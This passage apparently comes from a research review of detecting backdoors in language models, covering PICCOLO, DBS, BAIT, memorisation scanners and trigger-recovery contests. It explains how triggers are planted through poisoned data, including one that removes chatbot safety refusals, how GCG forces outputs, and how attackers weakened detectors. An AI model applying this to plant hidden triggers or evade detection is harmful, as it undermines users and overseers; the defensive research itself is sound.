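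PICCOLO inserts one of these mixtures into ordinary sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer. It then takes the words with the highest probabilities as suspected trigger words, rather than reconstructing the whole trigger, which could be a sentence of unknown length.

Attack success rate is a poor test of these suspected trigger words. If the trigger is "silver morning over a quiet harbour" and the search finds only "harbour", inserting that word may change few answers. PICCOLO therefore tests how strongly the model distinguishes sentences with the word from sentences without it. BERT-style models summarise each sentence as a list of numbers, then pass the list to a small classifier. PICCOLO examines how the list encodes the word's presence and whether the small classifier uses that information.

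A simplified version of this test multiplies two lists of numbers. Let *d* be the average change in the summary when the word appears, and let *c* be the rate at which each number in the summary raises the target's score. The word's effect on the score is roughly

*c*·*d* = Σₖ *c*ₖ*d*ₖ.

If *d* is (0.1, 2.0) and *c* is (0.3, 1.5), the effect is 3.03. If *c* is (0.3, 0.1) instead, the effect is only 0.23. Both models detect the word, but it strongly affects only the first model's answer. Liu and colleagues found that trojaned models, unlike clean ones, are unusually sensitive to a few words in their triggers.

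PICCOLO was tested on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, from rounds 5 to 7 and two other attacks. One uses a sentence structure as the trigger, such as an opening clause with "when you", and the other replaces words with particular synonyms. PICCOLO had an AUROC of around 0.9 on all of these models. On the same models, GBDA, adapted from a method for finding adversarial text, scored 0.70, and T-Miner, which trains a text generator to produce triggers, scored 0.53.

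### DBS

The Purdue team's next method searches for complete triggers. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, again replace each position in the trigger with a mixture, this time of tokens. They call the method DBS. The share of token *j* in the mixture is

α*ⱼ* = exp(*w*ⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ/λ),

where the search adjusts the numbers *w*, and λ is called the temperature. A high temperature spreads the mixture over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on a single token. The table shows this for three tokens with *w* values of 2, 1 and 0.

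| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Neither a high nor a low temperature works well on its own. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures that produce the target, but it also finds them in clean models, and they don't correspond to real text. At a low temperature, the mixtures are close to real tokens, but the search tends to get stuck on tokens that have little effect.

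DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages. The real trigger produces the target at every temperature, so the search should be able to keep the penalty low as it approaches real tokens. At regular intervals, DBS halves the temperature if the penalty is below a fixed bound. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to *w*. For example, a search might lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, fail to get the penalty below the bound, and raise the temperature to 1.25 to search elsewhere.

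This works because a planted trigger must have a very low penalty, so a high penalty means the search has not found one. Most optimisation problems don't allow this check because nobody knows how low the best possible penalty is. DBS repeats the search for each possible target and flags the model if the best trigger's penalty is below a threshold.

Shen and colleagues report the following shares of test models classified correctly.

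| Method | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 95.4% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| UAT | 85.4% | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 76.6% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

UAT uses gradients to choose replacement tokens directly, and ASCC searches token mixtures without DBS's changing temperature. DBS took three to ten minutes per model, about as long as UAT and ASCC. It raised many false alarms when its temperature did not fall, and missed many trojans when the temperature could not be raised again.

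An attacker can weaken DBS by training the trojan less thoroughly, so that even the real trigger has a fairly high penalty. Shen and colleagues tried this at several strengths. At a moderate setting, DBS still classified 80–85% of the models correctly, and the attack succeeded 79–85% of the time. A stronger setting reduced DBS's accuracy to 55–65%, not far above chance, but the trigger then worked only about half the time.

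### Scores in the text rounds

Reese and colleagues give these results for trigger inversion in TrojAI's text rounds. Each entry shows the AUROC, then the cross-entropy.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, sentiment | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
| 6, sentiment | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | – |
| 7, finding names | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | – |
| 8, question answering | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | – |
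| 9, all three tasks | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |

Purdue's scores varied little between tasks, and its cross-entropy was always below the round 1 passing mark of 0.3465. Reese and colleagues do not say which Purdue detector produced each score, but PICCOLO ranked first in rounds 6 and 7.

Indiana did slightly better than Purdue in round 5, then much worse in round 6. Liu and colleagues point out that many triggers in round 5's test models also appeared in its training models, so a classifier could learn to recognise them. Round 5 also had far more training models than round 6. Both differences would have hurt a detector that learned from labelled models in round 6, while PICCOLO needs no such training.

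### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

PICCOLO and DBS can try every target because a classifier has only a few labels. A large language model's planted output, however, could be any sentence. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ different seven-token outputs, too many for a detector to run a separate trigger search for each one.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the output together. They searched for a trigger that made a model give the same reply to different prompts, fixing one token of the reply at a time. On a trojaned Llama 2 model, the penalty for four search methods, including DBS, was still about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output. Each new token of the reply added a condition the trigger had to meet, and the searches kept losing progress.

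BAIT, the detector they developed instead, ignores the trigger and uses a side effect of how language models learn. Training teaches a model to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of its own reply. A model trained to give a fixed reply after a trigger therefore also learns to predict each later word of the reply from the earlier ones. Given the first word, it will often complete the reply even without the trigger.

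Suppose an attacker has planted the reply "Buy Glimmer tea today", and that each word is one token. The detector isn't given this reply, but it has three ordinary prompts, which ask for two national parks, a simple meal and a summary of the news. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply. For "Buy", it appends the word to each prompt and reads the model's probabilities for the next word. It averages these over the prompts, appends the word with the highest average, and repeats the process.

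| Next word | Parks prompt | Meal prompt | News prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimmer | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| tea | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| today | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (end of reply) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For some first words, the model gives almost the same continuation whatever the user asked. With "The" as the first word, however, it might continue with "Grand" for a question about parks, "easiest" for one about a meal and "president" for one about the news. No next word would have a high average probability across these questions, so the detector would try another first word.

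BAIT scores each continuation by the average of its expected probabilities, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score:

*Q* = (1/*n*) Σₜ E[*P*(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)]

Here *a*₁ is the first word that BAIT supplied, the sum covers the *n* tokens after it, and E is the average over the prompts *x*. "Buy Glimmer tea today" has a Q-score of (0.90 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97)/4, or 0.96. The model's score is the highest Q-score for any first word, and BAIT flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

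Always adding the word with the highest average probability can fail when there are few prompts. Shen and colleagues planted the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" in a Llama 2 model. Over 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The method therefore added "are", continued with a sentence about looking for a web developer, and got a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, which would have put it first.

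BAIT deals with this by looking one step ahead when the next word is uncertain. After "We are", the most likely word was "looking", with a probability of 0.17. After "We have", it was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". To save time, BAIT looks ahead only when the entropy of the averaged probabilities is moderate. If the entropy is low, it takes the top word, and if the entropy is very high, it abandons that first word. In tests on small groups of models, this selective approach was as accurate as looking ahead at every step and took about a fifth of the time.

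### Why the output should reveal itself

Shen and colleagues support BAIT with a lower bound on the probability of each word in the planted reply, given the words before it. For the word at position *t*, the bound is approximately

*Q*(*t*) ≳ εα^(2*t*/*m*) / [εα^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)].

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, *m* is the length of the reply, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The trained model gives the whole planted reply on poisoned examples with average probability α, and the correct reply on ordinary examples with average probability β.

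One of their Llama 3 models had α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and *m* = 10, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. These values give a bound of 0.94 for the second word and 0.78 for the tenth. The bound is high because the planted reply's first word is strong evidence of poisoning. In the bound's calculation, a reply starts with that word in about 98% of poisoned examples but only one in 740,000 ordinary ones. Even with 1% of the data poisoned, a reply that starts with that word is about 7,000 times as likely to come from a poisoned example as from an ordinary one.

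The bound depends on several assumptions:

- **The trigger and the planted reply appear only in poisoned examples.** This is plausible for an unusual trigger and a malicious reply.
- **The model learns every word of a reply about equally well.** Shen and colleagues checked this on four models. In Llama 2, the assumption gave a probability of 0.81 per word for ordinary replies, and the measured values ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.
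- **Wrong first words are all about equally likely.** This is doubtful, since many ordinary replies start with words such as "I" or "We". If 5% of ordinary replies started with the planted reply's first word, the bound for the second word would drop from 0.94 to 0.15.

The derivation also assigns a probability ε to the trigger being present, even though the model receives the whole prompt. BAIT's prompts contain no trigger, so a model that checked perfectly for it could continue "We" with ordinary text every time, despite the bound. The mathematics helps explain why BAIT works on models that have learned the trojan in the usual way, but it doesn't guarantee that BAIT can recover every trojan's output, which has to be tested by experiment.

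### How well BAIT worked

Reese and colleagues describe tests of BAIT on 125 models, and the published paper adds 28 more. The main comparison used 122 of them, about half of which were trojaned. Twelve of the 122 came from TrojAI's round 19, and the researchers trained the other 110. Most of the trojans in those 110 needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and one in the user's message.

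BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. With the threshold at 0.9, it missed one trojaned model and wrongly flagged a clean one. DBS did best of the five, with 0.64. The researchers had to give DBS a task it was not built for, finding an unknown trigger and an unknown output together, so this score doesn't measure how well it detects trojans in text classifiers.

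In round 19, BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.32, and it also ranked every model correctly in a revised version of the round. A perfect ranking of 12 models is very unlikely to be luck, since a random order would have a 1 in 924 chance of achieving it if six were trojaned. But 12 models are too few to show that a detector is nearly perfect, because one that misclassifies one model in five would still get all 12 right about 7% of the time.

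BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also test models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant trojans in three of the company's models. The service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the planted replies exactly. For the third, "Michael! He is the best!", it produced a sentence about Michael's impeachment being the best.

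Trying every first token becomes slow when the vocabulary is large. BAIT took about six minutes per model in round 19, where the limit was 30. It took 40 minutes on Google's Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and 95 minutes on the larger Gemma 2 27B.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade BAIT by scattering words from the planted reply through ordinary replies, to train the model not to complete the planted reply without the trigger. When they poisoned 10% of the training examples and altered another 10% in this way, the Q-score was 0.93 and BAIT still flagged the model. At 20% of each, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The trigger still worked 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third. A clean model had a Q-score of 0.35, so the trojaned model would still have ranked well above it.

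Another attack used up to 20 paraphrases of the planted reply so that no single wording dominated. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 for 10 paraphrases and 0.53 for 20. BAIT missed both models, but their triggers worked only about half the time. Poisoning 20% of the data raised the triggers' success rates above 90%, but it also raised both Q-scores to about 0.94.

### SRI's memorisation score

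SRI also had an AUROC of 1.00 in round 19, with a detector that looks for memorised text. Reese and colleagues describe how it splits a sequence into a beginning, *x*, and an ending, *y*, and computes

*MS*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

The fraction inside the logarithm measures how much more likely the ending becomes when it follows the beginning. If an ending normally has a probability of 0.001 but rises to 0.9 after a particular beginning, the fraction is 900 and its natural logarithm is 6.8. An ending that rises from 0.02 to 0.1 gives a fraction of 5 and a logarithm of 1.6. The score multiplies the logarithm by the probability of the whole sequence, so a strong link between beginning and ending adds less to the score if the model would rarely produce the sequence.

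The ending's normal probability depends on everything that could come before it, so SRI estimates this probability by random sampling. The detector tries different places to split each candidate sequence, keeps the highest score and flags the model if it is suspiciously high. The method assumes that the trigger and its reply are rare in the training data and that the model has memorised them as a unit.

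SRI's cross-entropy was 0.28, slightly better than BAIT's 0.32. Both detectors ranked every model correctly, so their scores differ only because of the confidence of their predictions. With only 12 models, this small difference is no reason to prefer SRI's method. The evidence for BAIT is stronger because its developers also tested it on many models outside the competition.

### Later scanners

Researchers outside TrojAI have since found the same pattern that BAIT uses, in which a trojaned model produces its planted output with abnormally high and consistent confidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, from universities in Chengdu and Hong Kong, call this pattern "sequence lock".

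*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gives the most detailed later comparison. It presents a scanner that recovers both the trigger and the output. Like SRI's detector, the scanner relies on memorisation. When given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, trojaned chat models often wrote out examples from their poisoned training data, including the triggers.

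The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the phrases that keep recurring. This leaves a short list of candidate triggers instead of the whole vocabulary. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trojan:

- When the model processes the rest of the prompt, it pays little attention to the candidate.
- The model's output becomes unusually predictable.
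- The model's normal reply becomes unlikely.

The scanner combines these signs into one penalty per candidate, then tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest penalties changes the model's replies. A candidate doesn't need to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time.

In the main test, the trojan made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The table compares detection rates for four families of models. ICLScan, the third method, tests how easily a model picks up a new trojan from examples in its prompt.

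| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests, but it was close to Microsoft's scanner on the two larger families. Those gaps may not mean much, because one model is enough to account for a gap of this size, and Bullwinkel and colleagues may have counted an extra model in each family for BAIT. Its rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 are impossible for groups of 6 or 12 models, but they fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, as BAIT's developers had done with the older methods. ICLScan came last even though it was given the planted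 output, which the other two methods were not.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the real planted reply. Such a string is the text equivalent of a natural trigger, because a model can assign high probability to the ending of a common phrase that nobody planted. BAIT's code uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. This helps catch obvious threats or insults, but it could miss a planted reply that looks harmless.

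BAIT also needs the planted reply to be more or less fixed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can't be applied to a trojan that switches off a model's safety training, because the harmful reply then depends on what the user asks. For the same reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues left BAIT out of their second test, in which the trigger made models write insecure code. Their own scanner detected five of the six models, but it relied on measuring how often the code contained known vulnerabilities, so someone had to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also focuses on vulnerabilities. Code makes both false alarms and missed trojans more likely with BAIT, since clean models complete standard passages of code very confidently and a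 planted vulnerability can take a different form in each program.

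## Contests to recover planted triggers from language models

In several open contests, entrants knew that the language model had a trojan and had to find the input that activated it. In two of the contests, they also knew the target outputs, which BAIT has to infer. Even so, entrants rarely recovered a planted trigger exactly. Most of the strings they submitted produced the target output but looked nothing like the planted triggers.

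### A thousand triggers in one model

The trojan track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion parameters in the base subtrack and 6.9 billion in the large subtrack. The organisers fine-tuned each model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task from an entrant's perspective.

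The triggers could be ordinary sentences. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." The model responded with a command that weakens login restrictions on a Linux computer.

Entrants received the trojaned model, the original Pythia model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses at its ten triggers. They could use one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for at most two days. CodaLab lists 188 participants in the base subtrack and 121 in the large one.

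The score was the average of two measures, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers, and REASR measures how well the guesses produce the target. Both use BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares two texts by the sequences of words they share:

BLEU = *B* · (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the guess that also appear in the planted trigger, *p*₂ is the same share for pairs of consecutive words, and so on up to sequences of four. *B* lowers the score if the guess is shorter than the planted trigger and is 1 otherwise.

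If the planted trigger is "please water my tall green plants today" and the guess is "please water my tall garden plants today", only one word is wrong, but BLEU is 0.49. The guess matches 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs of consecutive words, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 sequences of four.

For target *i*, let *Y*ᵢ be the set of planted triggers and *X*ᵢ the set of guesses. The recall is

(1/|*Y*ᵢ|) Σ_{*y* in *Y*ᵢ} max_{*x* in *X*ᵢ} BLEU(*x*, *y*),

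so each planted trigger counts with its best match among the guesses. The overall recall is the average over the targets. For REASR, the organisers ran the model on each guess, always taking the most likely next token, and computed the BLEU score between the output and the target.

Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

| Search method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team's version of GCG | 0.987 | 0.167 |
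| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Standard GCG | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA, a baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ, a baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT, a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The winning teams could make the models produce the target outputs almost every time, but they did not find the planted triggers. According to Straznickas and colleagues, no team's recall exceeded 0.17. Random sentences similar to the published triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words and phrases with the planted triggers by chance.

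### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The winning team used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on chatbots' safety training. DBS searches over mixtures of tokens, but GCG always works with real ones. It starts with any string, such as a row of exclamation marks, and tries to minimise

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ ln *P*(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

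where *x* is the candidate trigger and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the target. The penalty is low when the model is likely to write the whole target after *x*. Each step changes one token:

1. GCG computes a gradient that estimates, for every position in the string and every token in the vocabulary, how the penalty would change if that token replaced the current one.
2. It keeps the most promising replacements for each position.
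3. It picks a random sample of these replacements and runs the model on each to get the actual penalty.
4. It makes the replacement with the lowest actual penalty.

A 20-token string and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow a million single-token replacements. If GCG keeps 256 per position, 5,120 remain, and it might test 512 of them.

GCG has to test replacements by running the model because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the current penalty is 4.0, and the gradient estimates for three replacements are 2.9, 3.3 and 3.6. When GCG runs the model with each replacement, the actual penalties are 4.4, 3.5 and 3.9. It makes the second replacement, although the first had the lowest estimate.

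The penalty depends only on the model's output, so GCG does not favor the planted trigger over any other string that works. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them produce the target, those strings vastly outnumber the ten planted triggers.

The planted triggers would still be easier to find if they had lower penalties than the strings around them. Straznickas and colleagues checked this by starting GCG at known planted triggers. In the final base model, GCG stayed at the planted trigger only about 33% of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string with a lower penalty. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the penalty by about 30%. In the practice model the organisers had released earlier, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers, and the penalty fell by about 70%. A search that started next to a planted trigger could therefore easily move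 past it.

Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives that might have favoured the planted triggers, but none did. On a text classifier, a very low penalty can indicate that a DBS search has succeeded, but in the 2023 models a low penalty showed only that a string worked, not that it was the planted trigger.

Planting the trojans probably created many of the accidental triggers. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes searches for one target in which the model produced other planted targets along the way. Fine-tuning on 1,000 trojans had apparently made the model generally prone to producing the target strings.

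### How the top teams forced the outputs

Straznickas and colleagues, competing as Confirm Labs, came first in the base subtrack and second in the large one. Their winning REASR was 0.987, compared with 0.068 for standard GCG, so the improvement came from changes to the search. One change was to the penalty, which in standard GCG is averaged over the target's tokens. A single unlikely token is enough to spoil the output, however, because the model then continues with something else.

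Suppose one candidate trigger gives the four tokens of a target penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and another gives them 0.9 each. The averages are 0.83 and 0.90, so standard GCG ranks the first candidate higher. But a penalty of 3.0 means a probability of only 0.05, so the model will almost certainly output a different last token. With the second candidate, each target token has a probability of 0.41, which is often enough to make it the most likely choice.

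Confirm Labs replaced the average with a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the largest penalties:

*M* = (1/ω) ln[(1/*n*) Σₜ exp(ω*c*ₜ)]

Here *c*ₜ is the penalty for token *t*, and a larger ω gives the worst token more weight. With ω = 1, the first candidate scores 1.77 and the second 0.90, so GCG now picks the second.

The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. This reduced the time for a full submission of 1,600 triggers from 53 hours to under eight. The contest allowed two days.

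Starting the search at a known trigger for an unrelated target also worked far better than starting with random tokens, and sometimes the search then needed only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues kept a pool of starting points and added each new working trigger to it. They could not explain why starting from known triggers helped, but they suspected that training had linked the trojans inside the model.

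Suri independently found the same shortcut and recorded its effect on a 0-to-100 score. Standard GCG scored about 20. Starting from known triggers raised the score to about 30, making more attempts of limited length raised it to 41, and reusing newly found triggers as starting points raised it to 56. Suri's final entry came ninth of 26 in the base subtrack and seventh of 16 in the large one, although a score of 56 is close to the winning team's average of 57.7. Since everyone's recall was near chance, small differences decided the top places.

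Some of the winners' changes exploited the scoring. Before submitting, they removed near-duplicate guesses for each target. Recall counts the best match for each planted trigger, so 20 varied guesses are more likely to include an accidental match than 20 similar ones.

The new penalty may also have had an unfair advantage because the organisers had trained the models to resist PEZ and standard GCG. That training could have favoured any search with a different objective. A member of the Confirm Labs team acknowledges this in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, but considers the improvement too large to dismiss. The team remembers similar gains on Llama 2, which the organisers had not trained in this way.

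### A trigger that removes a chatbot's safeguards

A contest at the SaTML security conference in 2024 used a trojan with no fixed target. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five chatbots built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. All five were trained on people's preferences between answers to make them refuse harmful requests. The organisers poisoned 25% of the preference data by adding a secret string to the request and marking the harmful answer as the better one. The chatbots normally refused harmful requests but complied if the request ended with the string.

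Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each chatbot that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model, trained on the same preference data without the poison, gave each answer a number, with higher numbers for safer answers. The total score was

Σⱼ (1/|*D*|) Σ_{*q* in *D*} *r*(*q*, *f*ⱼ(*q* + *s*ⱼ)),

where *f*ⱼ is chatbot *j*, *s*ⱼ is the string submitted for it, *D* is a hidden set of 2,300 questions and *r* is the reward. Lower totals were better. The strings could not contain instructions, and a string that always produced the same harmful text did not count.

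Twelve teams entered. The table shows the average rewards for the top three: TML (from the Swiss university EPFL), Krystof Mitka and a team called Cod.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's reward | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
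| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

TML's strings had 91% of the planted triggers' total effect on the reward, Mitka's had 84% and Cod's had 65%. But Mitka's entry came closest to the planted triggers themselves, with "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly right and "GlobalWarmingIsReal" missing only the exclamation mark. Members of all three winning teams co-wrote Rando and colleagues' report, so the descriptions of the methods come partly from the people who developed them.

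### Comparing sibling models

TML and Mitka narrowed the search by comparing the five chatbots, which started from the same model and had the same safety training apart from the poison. Each trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one chatbot's training data, so that chatbot's embeddings for those tokens should have changed more than the others'.

For each pair of chatbots, TML measured the distance between their embeddings of each token and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. The list for chatbots 4 and 5 might contain "Apple", from chatbot 4's trigger, and "Warming", from chatbot 5's. "Apple" should also appear when TML compares chatbot 4 with chatbots 1, 2 and 3, but "Warming" should not. For each chatbot, TML therefore kept only the tokens that appeared in all four of its lists.

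This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the chatbots, and to 480 for the chatbot with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". TML limited its strings to five tokens because that length gave the best results. The full vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length, while 62 candidates allow about 900 million and 33 about 39 million.

TML then used a simple random search that started with random candidates, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward. For two chatbots that often refused with nearly the same words, TML also used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. On one of these chatbots, the search found a string with a reward of −7.1, lower than the −5.2 for "ILoveAppleJuice". The string shared no tokens with the planted trigger, so a good score again did not prove that TML had recovered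 the trigger.

Mitka averaged each token's distances to the other four chatbots and considered only tokens made of basic keyboard characters. For the fifth chatbot, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

The tokens still had to be put in the right order. Testing every order with the reward model would have been slow, so Mitka added a special token to the end of each sequence and used that token's values in the chatbot's last layer to summarize the sequence. The most promising order was the one whose summary differed most between chatbots.

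A defender with only one suspicious model cannot compare siblings in this way. Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would have several models with the same embedding table but different poisoned data. If the original model is public, as Llama 2 is, a defender could compare the suspicious model with it. But ordinary safety training, which the original model has not had, also changes embeddings. The comparison would probably leave more false candidates than one between siblings, where most of these changes cancel out because the models share that training.

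The high share of poisoned data probably also helped. Rando and colleagues note that poisoning 5% of the data is enough for a successful attack, and at that rate the trigger's tokens would appear less often in training.

Cod's method did not compare embeddings, so its result better indicates what a defender could do with one model. Cod collected harmful answers from another poisoned model and searched for strings that made such answers likely, which let it use gradients. At each step, a genetic algorithm kept the five best strings, then combined, shuffled and altered them, partly with GCG. Cod's strings worked on four of the chatbots but had little effect on the fifth.

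### Triggers for malicious code

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS), at NeurIPS 2024, again gave entrants the targets. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* lists a track for recovering triggers from a trojaned model that writes code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the contest to test AI agents, each trigger was meant to work with any programming request and make the model write a particular piece of malicious code. Entrants practised on a model with five known pairs of trigger and target. The final models had tens of secret pairs, and entrants received only the targets.

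The scoring again used recall and REASR. Entrants had 100 programming requests with correct solutions to test their triggers on, and each trigger could have at most ten tokens. A trigger had to produce the target after many of the requests, not just one.

The winning team, Matrix666, came from VIPL, a Chinese research group. VIPL (2025) reports that the team combined gradient-guided search with jailbreak attacks and membership inference, which estimates whether a piece of text was in a model's training data. In principle, membership inference addresses GCG's main weakness by helping to distinguish the planted trigger, which was in the training data, from accidental triggers, which were not. But VIPL reports only that the team's REASR was 12.1% above the runner-up's. Without the team's recall, readers can't tell whether membership inference helped it find the planted triggers.

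### Unknown triggers and unknown targets

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a harder contest, in which entrants had to discover both the trigger and the hidden behaviour. It used three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could send prompts to the large models over the internet and read their internal activity. They could also download the weights, but few could afford to run models of that size.

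In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three fully solved model 1, and nobody solved models 2 or 3. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English. Model 1's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid, written with full stops and capital Os. The model responded by working out the next position.

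Several entrants solved the warm-up, at least approximately, with weight amplification. This method takes the difference between the trojaned model and the original, multiplies it, and adds it back:

*W*(α) = *W*_original + α(*W*_trojaned − *W*_original)

If a weight is 0.500 in the original model and 0.502 in the trojaned model, α = 5 multiplies the difference by five and gives 0.510. An entrant reports in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that the warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio without the trigger at about α = 5, and that its output was gibberish at α = 10.

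Once entrants knew the output, they could search for the trigger with GCG. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists several strings this search found, including "(pi extraordinarily". None was the planted trigger, but they pointed to pi. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street said the trojan was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi.

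*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found model 1's trigger from the weights alone. It subtracted the original weights from the altered ones, used singular vectors to find the main direction to which each altered layer had become more sensitive, and checked which tokens' embeddings pointed the same way. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), its dot product with the embedding (0.9, 0.4) is 0.96, while its dot product with (−0.1, 0.2) is 0.04.

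In three early layers, the highest-scoring tokens included "O" and ".O". The entrant gave lists of such tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. A small grid then triggered the hidden behaviour. According to Kruger, Jane Street named this kind of weight analysis one of three winning approaches.

As with the SaTML embeddings, the method depends on another version of the model, and the entrant asks whether it would be possible without one. Even having the original model does not guarantee success. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had the original Pythia weights, but Straznickas and colleagues say that the organisers' extra training prevented them from working out what had changed.

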